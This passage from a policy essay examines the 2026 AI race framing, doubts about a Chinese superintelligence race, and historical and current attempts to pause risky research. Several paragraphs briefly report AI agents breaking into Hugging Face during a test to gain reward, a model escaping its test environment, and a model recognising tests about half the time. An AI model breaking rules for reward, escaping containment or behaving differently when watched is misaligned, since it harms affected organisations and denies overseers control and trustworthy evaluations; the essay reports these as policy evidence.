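In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went much further and recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Tegmark, 2024, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*). *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the competition "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. At a House hearing that June, a member warned that China's Communist Party would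 seize "another critical technology" if America failed to act (U.S. Congress, 2025, hearing transcript). Before the hearing, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told Semafor that America also had "a whole pile of other work" to do on safety and security, though Semafor reported that he thought America was poised to win.

The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. That November it launched the Genesis Mission, which it compared directly with the Manhattan Project. The mission directs the Department of Energy to train AI on government scientific data to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. It differs from the programme the commission had asked for because it treats AI as a tool rather than the goal.

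The race language grew stronger in 2026. In January David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, warned that too much pessimism could cause America to lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). In September, after several AI executives had asked for a slower pace, Trump posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (LBC, *Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warns of 'exponential' threat of AI*).

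### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its stated purpose is to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Clayton had explained his thinking in remarks the Wall Street Journal published the day before. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, according to the AFP report in The Standard, *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'*. He argued that coming second would increase the dangers from America's adversaries, including dangers nobody had identified yet.

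He makes the same argument that Frisch and Peierls made in 1940, that the best protection against a rival's weapon is to have it first. This worked for the bomb because possessing it deterred an attack. It doesn't obviously work for an AI that its makers can't control, since whoever builds it first would also be the first to have an accident.

*Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Clayton said in a press release that "winning the global super intelligence race" mattered for national security. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for artificial intelligence in general, so Clayton might have meant ordinary chatbots and cyber defence. His remark does not show a decision to build machines far more intelligent than people.

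The Force's work so far looks nothing like a crash programme either. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. After the Force's first meeting, on 15 October, Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* described a study of the risks, along with committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, but no laboratory or target date.

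Clayton's own comparison was with aviation. He told CNBC that America had "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Aviation is a better match than the bomb, because private companies built most of the industry and nobody expected the work to end. But Congress made safety compulsory as early as 1926, through a law under which officials licensed pilots and inspected aircraft, whereas the Force's charter directs it to prevent overregulation.

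### Who is racing in late 2026?

The companies are clearly in a technology race. In November 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported scores from Artificial Analysis, an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 61. The scores are so close that each company has a real rival and could lose the lead if it were delayed by a few months. Anthropic was selling shares to the public for the first time that week. An October AFP report in The Standard, *Anthropic co-founder renews call for robust regulation of frontier AI*, describes the companies as competing to attract as much investment as possible, and in it Clark compares the industry to a Formula One race at night, perhaps without brakes.

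Mowshowitz thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that they might not. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was less cautious, writing in November that "superintelligence is arriving." Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* treats his post partly as a response to another company's unverified mathematical proof. Executives have an interest in saying their products are about to change the world, but it is harder to see what Meta gains from Wang's further warning that people could lose control of such systems.

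It is less clear that governments are racing. The American government talks as if it were, restricts exports and helps companies to build. But it leaves the research, the spending and most of the decisions to competing firms. It has also at times loosened its own controls on chips, whereas in 1943 no official would have licensed the sale of enriched uranium to Germany. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the government let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

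### The case for the comparisons

People who want a Manhattan Project for AI make a serious argument that the normal pace of government is too slow if superintelligence might come soon and would give its owner lasting power over other countries. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner also argued in 2024 that only a country with a healthy lead could give up some of it to make its AI safe.

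Rendall and colleagues answer him by citing Katzke and Futerman's warnings about an attack by a rival and a dictatorship at home. They add that the plan needs a government that would stop to make its AI safe, and the current one has shown little interest in doing so. This last objection is the most practical, because a lead gives time for safety only if somebody decides to use it that way, and people in Washington cite the same lead as the reason not to slow down.

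The comparison with the two programmes also holds up on scale. Chessen and Martell, who want a large national effort, calculate that 0.4% of American GDP is now about $100 billion a year. They describe that share as the annual cost of both programmes, but it was the peak. Stargate's announced budget alone averages $125 billion a year. The money may not all be spent, but private companies now plan projects that only governments could once afford.

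Governments can also do things that companies can't, such as approve power stations quickly, share intelligence about spies and pay for safety research that has no customers. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a company meeting room. Military security might prevent some thefts of this kind, though Klaus Fuchs passed on the plutonium bomb's design from inside Los Alamos.

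### Is Apollo a better model?

Chessen and Martell think a national AI programme should copy Apollo. They have four objections to the Manhattan model:

- Secret, military development would make the public distrust AI. They blame the bomb for some of the fear of nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years.
- It would concentrate power in a few hands.
- It might provoke a race that America would lose. AI now needs huge data centres and power supplies, and China is very good at building such things. It planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035.
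- AGI would not be a "wonder weapon". They expect a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that rewards the country that uses it best.

Their alternative is an open, civilian programme that would teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, pay for approaches that companies neglect, and invest in safety, data and energy. They also want careful diplomacy, so that China sees a peaceful scientific project rather than a military one.

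The proposals are sensible, but they have little to do with Apollo. NASA organised the programme around landing a crew on the Moon and bringing it home, whereas Chessen and Martell want steady improvement in schools, clinics and offices, with no end date. The agricultural extension offices they mention, which taught American farmers new methods, are a closer comparison. They presumably chose the Apollo name because it has more popular appeal.

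Apollo is also an odd model for avoiding a race with China, because its main purpose was to beat the Soviet Union. Chessen and Martell still want "AI dominance" for the United States. A civilian programme might not do much to reassure a Chinese official who read their essay, particularly as they praise Apollo for technologies that also helped the military.

Even so, they have chosen the less harmful comparison. An open programme lets outsiders inspect the work and argue about the cost. Congress did this every year with Apollo but could not do it with the Manhattan Project.

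### Where the comparisons fail

Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, wrote their essay in about 2019, and the years since have tested it. They give these differences:

1. Physicists had done the hard science before the Manhattan Project started, whereas nobody understands the principles of intelligence.
2. The bomb was a well-defined problem, and everybody knew at the first test that it had worked. People don't agree on what would count as AGI.
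3. The war brought an unusual number of the world's experts into one project. AI researchers work for competing companies.
4. No AI project had anything like the Manhattan Project's money.
5. Fear of the Nazis drove the scientists on, and AI had no equivalent.

The point about money is out of date. The point about fear is partly out of date, because officials now speak of China much as Arthur Compton spoke of Germany. The argument about science turned out weaker than it looked. Martin and Halina thought a crash programme would be a risky investment while the principles were unknown, but companies found they could improve models predictably without understanding why they worked. The lack of theory matters more for safety, since engineers who can't explain a system's behaviour have trouble predicting what it will do next. The points about a clear goal and competing employers still hold.

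| | Manhattan Project | Apollo programme | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The government | The government | Mostly investors and customers |
| When is it finished? | When a bomb explodes | When a crew lands and returns | Nobody agrees |
| What is it good for? | A weapon | Prestige, and some useful inventions | Work of almost every kind, including military work |
| Does the winner control it? | Yes | Yes | Nobody knows for systems more capable than people |

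The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects to the comparison in a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin. He argues that it creates urgency and drama but also reassures people, and so gives a cleaned-up picture of the danger. He sees AI as new because it came from the private sector, from the technical and commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. The history of the transformer supports him. Private funding also means that nobody can end the race by refusing to pay for more, as Congress ended the Moon landings. If one company stopped, its customers could quickly switch to another.

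Gibbons finds one useful similarity between an American president, who can launch nuclear weapons on his own authority, and the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She notes that the harm from AI would come later and less directly, through people who misuse it. The comparison is a good argument for giving more people a say in a release. But it slightly overstates the executive's control, because a competitor may release a similar model anyway, and a president has no such competitor.

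The AI race has no agreed finish line. Rendall and colleagues mention that a few people think AGI has already arrived, while many others expect it within ten years. Competitors who disagree about whether it has arrived will not all stop at the same point. Companies also release a better model every few months, and each release starts a new contest. Scott Alexander's exception, an AI that improves itself too fast for anyone to catch up, would end the race, but competitors might not recognise this until afterwards.

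A uranium bomb has only one use, so a government can ban private ownership without disrupting anyone's business. AI, by contrast, is already part of ordinary work, and American companies even use models from China, their country's supposed rival. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb uses models from China's Alibaba in customer support, and that the company behind the coding tool Cursor built its main model on one from China's Moonshot AI. Wide use makes a lead less decisive, since the loser can buy or copy much of what the winner has. It also makes restraint far harder than it was with plutonium.

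A bomb stays where its owner puts it, but Max Tegmark thinks the winner of a race to AGI would lose control of what it had built. Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI, therefore calls it a "suicide race". He argues that a system better than people at every kind of thinking would also be better at AI research, and so would improve itself at a terrifying rate. Such a system would be better at AI research almost by definition, but rapid improvement doesn't necessarily follow, because it would still need chips, electricity and time for experiments. Tegmark also claims a scientific consensus that the evidence doesn't support. Rose Hadshar's judgement in a 2023 review, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, is fairer. She wrote that it is hard to be very confident either that the danger is large or that it doesn't exist.

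Present systems provide some evidence for the worry. Rendall and colleagues cite a reported incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test, as a case of AI knowingly breaking rules to get a reward. These agents were far from superintelligent, and people did stop them. But a winner that can't yet reliably control today's systems has no good reason to assume it will control much stronger ones.

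In *Against the Manhattan Project Framing of AI Alignment*, Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung extend the objection to safety research. They doubt that alignment is a single technical problem that scientists will one day declare solved. Whose values a system should follow, and how far people should trust it, are partly political questions. A crash programme could still fund useful experiments, but it would have no equivalent of the first bomb test to show that it had succeeded.

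Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison. It grew in pieces, began in the private sector, became useful almost everywhere and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The grid fits AI on the first three rows of the table but doesn't fit the fourth at all, because nobody ever worried that the electricity supply would resist being switched off. Martin and Halina do find one likeness with the Manhattan Project, in that its scientists built the bomb and then had almost no say in how politicians used it.

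### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues think China isn't yet racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and they find that China doesn't talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who goes further and concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

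Official Chinese plans mostly support them. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and industries would use AI, but none for reaching AGI. Even critics in Washington describe a similar approach. In August 2026 the US-China commission reported that China was collecting data from factories and businesses to train AI for industry, self-driving cars and humanoid robots, according to the Chinese outlet Guancha, citing Reuters. Using AI this widely could give China a large economic and military advantage, but it is different from racing to build a superintelligence.

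Open release supports the same conclusion. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a joint report in November on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It argues that China gives them away, with state support, so that other countries come to depend on them. If that is right, China is competing for users, as Huawei did with telephone equipment. A government that expected to dominate the world by having the best AI first would have strong reason not to let its companies give their models away.

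Ó hÉigeartaigh's "almost entirely" seems too strong. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as a goal in September 2025, and the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek has said that it aims for AGI. In 2016, Chinese scientists wrote about going beyond human intelligence. According to the commission's latest annual report, the Chinese military is seeking Nvidia's best chips (UA.News, *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, citing CNBC). Some Chinese companies do want to build superintelligence, and their government wants to lead in AI, but evidence is lacking that the state has combined these aims in a crash programme.

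China would also start such a race from behind. The commission thinks America still has far more computing power, mainly because of its export controls. The House report says much of China's apparent progress comes from training on the answers of American models. Copying in this way can keep a company close to the leader, but it can't put the company ahead. This should worry anyone who wants America to sprint, because a lead won't give it much time for safety or anything else if rivals can copy its advances within months.

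Public evidence can't rule out a secret programme. In 1961 the United States learned the truth about the missile gap by counting Soviet missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI this way. A data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a superintelligence or serving adverts. Still, it would be hard to hide large purchases of chips and power, or the disappearance of well-known researchers from public life. The House Rules Committee (2026) received a proposal in June for a permanent Pentagon group to monitor China's progress towards AGI. If its members were free to report that they had found nothing, the group would be a cheap way to check the claim on which so much American policy rests.

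Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, treats the answer as uncertain. He told PBS that he and a co-author set out eight possible worlds, and that only the first combines superintelligence that is close, a lead that is hard to overcome and a China determined to get there. A policy for that world could be very bad for the other seven. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin goes further in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He says the idea that the first country to reach AGI will rule the world is false and drives American policy.

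### How talk of a race could make it real

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely believed. Chinese leaders can't observe the White House's private deliberations, so they have to judge its intentions partly from what it says.

One speech should not change their minds much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they are 90% confident that America is not sprinting towards superintelligence. They would expect a sprinting America to talk about winning the race 90% of the time. They would expect the same talk from a restrained America 60% of the time, because politicians enjoy it. After hearing such talk, their confidence in American restraint should be

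(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.86.

The drop from 90% to 86% could start a race if leaders thought that losing would be as bad as a catastrophe. In the trust dilemma with two states, leaders who believed this needed about 87% confidence in their rival's restraint to hold back, so they would hold back before the speech and race after it. Without that belief, they needed only about 16%, and the drop would not change their decision. Race talk is therefore most dangerous when it also convinces the other side that coming second means ruin, which is roughly what "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests.

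If China responded by moving its best researchers into secret laboratories and no longer releasing models, American analysts would notice, just as Georgy Flerov noticed the missing physics papers in 1942. The response would look like proof of a race, and by the time the analysts reported one, they would be right. Similarly, the Soviet Union approved its Moon landing only after the United States had claimed for three years to be racing it there.

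Talk also changes policy at home, even if China doesn't respond. Opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already argue that rules would let competitors catch up. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than officials do and profit from policies that favor speed. Some of the people making these arguments surely believe them, but Congress can't easily tell which ones.

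Companies can also draw each other into a race. Anthropic says it competes at the front to set an example of responsible behaviour. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that this encourages rivals to copy the racing as well as the good behaviour, and that a company could set the same example from second place.

Race talk is only one of several causes of the AI race. AI would attract a lot of money even if politicians stopped mentioning China, and Beijing probably learned more about American intentions from the 2022 export controls than from any speech. But language is easier to change than chip policy, and officials could start by specifying which kind of AI they mean. As long as the White House uses "super intelligence" for every kind, Chinese analysts have to guess whether America is racing to build better office software or a machine that could disarm China.

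## Where can the sequence be interrupted?

A research stream is easiest to redirect at the start, when nobody has spent much money and no company depends on the result. Funders choose between projects anyway, so they could favour the safer ones. But as in the Collingridge dilemma, they have to choose before anybody knows what the research will lead to.

### Choosing which projects come first

Bostrom named this policy *differential technological development* in 2002. It means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. The aim is to change the order in which inventions arrive, so nobody has to stop an invention permanently.

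Suppose a dangerous capability will exist in ten years and a defence against it in twelve, and that each year in which the capability exists without the defence carries a 5% risk of disaster. The risk over those two years is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%. A grant that brings the defence forward by a year cuts the risk to 5%, but one that also brings the capability forward by a year leaves it at about 9.8% and starts the dangerous period a year earlier.

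The policy depends on funders being able to tell the two kinds of grant apart. Suppose a project shortens the unprotected period by a year if the funder has judged it correctly, and lengthens it by a year if not. A funder who is right 60% of the time then shortens the period by an average of only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 years per project.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, shows how often well-informed people disagree about these judgements. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one may feel safe enough to strike first. Some people told him that brain-computer interfaces were obviously protective, because they might help humans keep up with AI. Others thought they were obviously dangerous, because a company or government could use them to control people. Even vaccines can help an attacker who gives them to his own side first.

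In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up, partly because it could help people build defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few would now agree, and wonders whether people simply call a technology protective when it guards against whatever worries them at the time.

He still sees some use for the idea. He thinks people can often judge whether an existing technology reduces risk, as flame-retardant building materials fairly clearly do. For new technologies, he wants independent judges to repeat the assessment regularly. The policy is therefore more useful for deciding next year's grants than for choosing between routes to machine intelligence that may take decades.

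Steven Byrnes's plan for brain research is a form of differential development. He wants researchers to learn about innate drives before anyone works out how the cortex learns. His opponents' objection is an example of Nielsen's problem, since a map of the whole brain covers both the drives and the cortex. A funder could answer much of the objection by paying only for maps of the deeper regions, but those maps would omit the connections between those regions and the cortex.

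Bostrom doubted that anyone could ban a technology with large commercial potential. Nielsen replies that the locks on his house wouldn't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He thinks public opposition to nuclear power probably stopped or delayed some kinds of reactor, without any formal ban, by making them too expensive to develop.

### The bird flu dispute

If a risky project goes ahead, the next chance to interrupt the sequence comes when the researchers want to publish. The mousepox scientists had few rules to guide them in 2001. Ten years later, two groups studying bird flu had little more than an official advisory board.

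The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin wanted to know whether that could change. Both produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The researchers argued that the results would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics feared that an accident or a deliberate release could start a pandemic.

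In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals Science and Nature publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board had never made such a request before and could not enforce it. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference that September.

The following month, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of research, which they extended to about a year. A few dozen people could speak for most of the field, so the pause needed no treaty or inspectors.

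In March 2012 the board examined revised versions of the papers and changed its mind. It supported publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The new versions explained the risks and benefits more fully, and Fouchier's made clear that his ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to give the missing details only to the health researchers who needed them. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

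The board may have been right the second time, but it acted too late to do much good, because the viruses already existed and many people knew the results. Reviewers could have changed the experiments or refused to fund them before the work began, without any need to censor a paper.

American rules have moved in that direction, though not smoothly. The first policy, in March 2012, covered only listed experiments on listed organisms. In October 2014 the government stopped funding research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the halt in December 2017 and introduced a special review before funding, but only a handful of projects went through it. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for the most dangerous experiments and to replace the new policy within 120 days, but officials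 missed that deadline.

All these rules work mainly through government grants. A company that pays for its own research has much less reason to worry about them, which limits their value as a model for AI.

### Agreements made early

Scientists can also agree among themselves not to do certain research. The best-known case began in 1974, soon after biologists had learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had already postponed one of his experiments because colleagues thought it might be dangerous. In July he and ten others published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to put off certain types of experiment until scientists understood the risks. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

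About 150 people met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could restart, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and that a few experiments should wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these conclusions into guidelines for the scientists it funded. It gradually relaxed them as the work proved safer than people had feared.

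The organisers at Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. This made agreement easier, but it meant the meeting did not address people who intended harm. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building up its secret weapons programme.

A more recent case is *mirror life*, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in every living thing. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and might have few natural predators. They thought such bacteria were at least ten years away. Some of them had hoped to build mirror cells themselves. One of these, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her work towards a mirror cell.

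"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. It exempted single mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium on mirror cells. Neither recommendation is legally binding. The exemption may also be hard to apply, because some tools for making mirror-image medicines cheaply would bring a mirror cell closer, and scientists disagree about where to draw the line.

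AI in 2026 is very different from both.

| | DNA research, 1974–75 | Mirror life, 2024 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree? | A small number of laboratories | A few research groups and their funders | Several large companies and at least two governments |
| What money is at stake? | Mostly research grants | Mostly research grants | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year |
| How close is the prize? | First products years away | At least ten years | Products already on sale |
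| What did people agree to? | A pause of several months, then safety rules | Not to build the organisms | Audits, talks and short delays |

Timing mattered at Asilomar. Genentech, the first company built on the new methods, was founded less than two years after Berg's letter. If investors had already been waiting for products, some of the scientists at the conference would have had shares to consider. People also gave up very little with mirror life, because a mirror bacterium has few obvious uses that a mirror-image molecule doesn't, so it is a weaker test of restraint than it may seem.

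Whole brain emulation is still much closer to mirror life than to AI. Its goal is distant, and the field is small enough for all its researchers to meet in one place and agree, for example, to consult one another before publishing a general account of how the cortex learns. But the mirror-life scientists could name what nobody should build, while emulation researchers still disagree about whether a wiring map helps or harms. Brain-inspired AI is further along in the sequence, since Flourish and its investors already have a financial interest in the answer.

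### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It didn't bind their employers, but Anthropic's chief executive adopted the phrase two months later.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly, because AI was beginning to speed up its own development and the July attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of AI agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weaker models of that time, but that they had plenty to study in current models.

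Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian countries, limited to what they could verify. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI later made the same promise. In October METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, agreed to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. The next month it reported that AI help was making the company's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

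The second step could break competition law, which is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. A pact to slow down could look like a cartel. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, treat this as a risk that companies can reduce. Amodei thought some kinds of coordination would need the government's help.

Companies have paused without a pact. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) calls the decision expensive and admirable. But it adds that the testers later told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model, Astra, was safe, partly because it recognised about half the time that it was being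 tested, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

A promise to pause means little if outsiders can't tell when the pause ends. OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping both training and testing of its most capable models. By the end of November it was unclear whether that pause was still in force, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

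### A speed limit and a capability limit

On 30 November both companies made new proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws to require risk assessments, independent tests and outside evaluators, to limit how quickly AI could improve itself, and to pace the development of the most advanced models. He still opposed a complete halt, which he thought neither possible nor desirable.

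Anthropic also announced that it had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, though Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days.

A 14-day wait makes little difference in today's race. If a new model doubled the speed of research, a company that kept using the old one for two weeks would lose only about seven days of work at the new speed. The wait would matter much more in the runaway case that worries Amodei most, where models could build their own successors in a few days. It would then allow at most 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow only four to six. This assumes that the company keeps to the rule even when two weeks have become very valuable.

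OpenAI proposed limiting how capable models become rather than how fast they improve. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. Under their plan, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each capability threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

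To set the thresholds, OpenAI favours *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₜ to the t words that actually come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(−1/t).

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Perplexity is an attractive measure because it falls fairly predictably as models grow, which lets a company anticipate when its models will reach a threshold.

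The measure is also easy to misuse, because the result depends on which text the company chooses and how its software divides that text into pieces. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories would find their scores hard to compare. He also accepts that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more capable without exceeding the limit. OpenAI's published scores come from internal code that nobody outside the company can check, and its proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

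### The White House accord and the talks with China

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says the accord mainly covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says officials were considering whether to give it legal force.

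On 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, each is to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Adding a timetable to the signed accord is real progress, but the commitments concern how companies check their models, so a company could meet every deadline and still train more powerful models as fast as it liked.

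In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two sides would meet for the dialogue by November. The channel could help if, for example, American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing had to decide whether it was under attack. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* pointed out that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

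Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that a human should be involved in any major military operation that uses AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the agreement as an important achievement but said it had nothing to do with competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the talks, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of closer cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Interfax-Ukraine reported that Trump said at the same summit he would not allow any "globalist" regulation to restrain AI.

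The two leaders found it easiest to agree not to do something neither wanted to do. A president gains little by letting a machine start a major operation, whereas slowing research would mean giving up something both governments value.

### Keeping options open

RAND has suggested a strategy, called "Freedom of Action", for a government that doesn't know which of these measures it will need. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises it as spending money now so that the United States can still choose later. RAND's advice is not binding.

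RAND compares seven basic strategies. They range from a worldwide halt to relying on markets to make AI safe, and include developing superintelligence jointly with China. The best choice depends on five unknowns: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can restrain themselves together, whether one country could gain a decisive lead, and whether controls on technology can stop a rival. If danger is near, for instance, the case for a halt is strong if countries can restrain themselves, but otherwise a halt would need coercion.

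RAND therefore recommends measures that would help in several of these situations, such as better ways to verify agreements, more safety research and emergency plans. This is sensible, because reliable inspection methods have to be developed well before a treaty needs them. The weakness is that some options disappear while a government waits. A limit on AI would have been much easier to agree before companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

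The strategy is also meant to secure an American advantage, so a Chinese official might see some of the same preparations as part of a race. Clark thinks current American policy puts nearly all its effort into going faster. He co-founded Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the attempts of 2026 mostly support his view.

### The case against restraint

Critics of restraint point out that delay also harms people. Amodei makes the same point, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI could save a million lives a year, to use an invented figure, a six-week delay would mean about 115,000 more deaths.

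A careful supporter of the delay can do the same arithmetic. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the delay would break even by lowering its probability by about 0.0014 percentage points. But this calculation would justify almost any delay, because nobody can measure such a small change in risk and anyone can claim to have achieved it. The important question is therefore what people do with the time. Anthropic says its delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. This is the right kind of evidence, though the number doesn't measure how serious the problems were.

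Past pauses also suggest that the benefits lost to a pause depend on its length and design. The pause before Asilomar lasted about seven months, and by 1978 scientists were using the new methods to make human insulin in bacteria. The American funding halt of 2014 lasted three years and at first stopped about twenty projects, but officials soon allowed roughly half of them to continue. A pause in training new AI models would leave existing ones in use, and 80,000 Hours argues that people haven't come close to getting all they can from these.

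The second objection is that restraint by one side benefits rivals who don't hold back. As in the payoff example with two states, the side that holds back alone can end up worse off than if both had raced. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows for this by stating that the company might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The least careful company could then lower the standard for the others.

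Holding back isn't always ruinous, however. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei says Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. The company still led the Artificial Analysis index in November. This is only one case, as told by the company itself, and it doesn't show that a firm in third place could do the same without serious harm. Amodei wants export controls to preserve America's lead over other countries while American companies slow down. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, which would leave room for some caution, though he was defending his government's policy when he said so.

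Weak verification is the most serious objection, because it makes the other two harder to answer. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its next training run or will see the run begin. Anthropic probably did move the date, because it had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share sale documents, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to continue.

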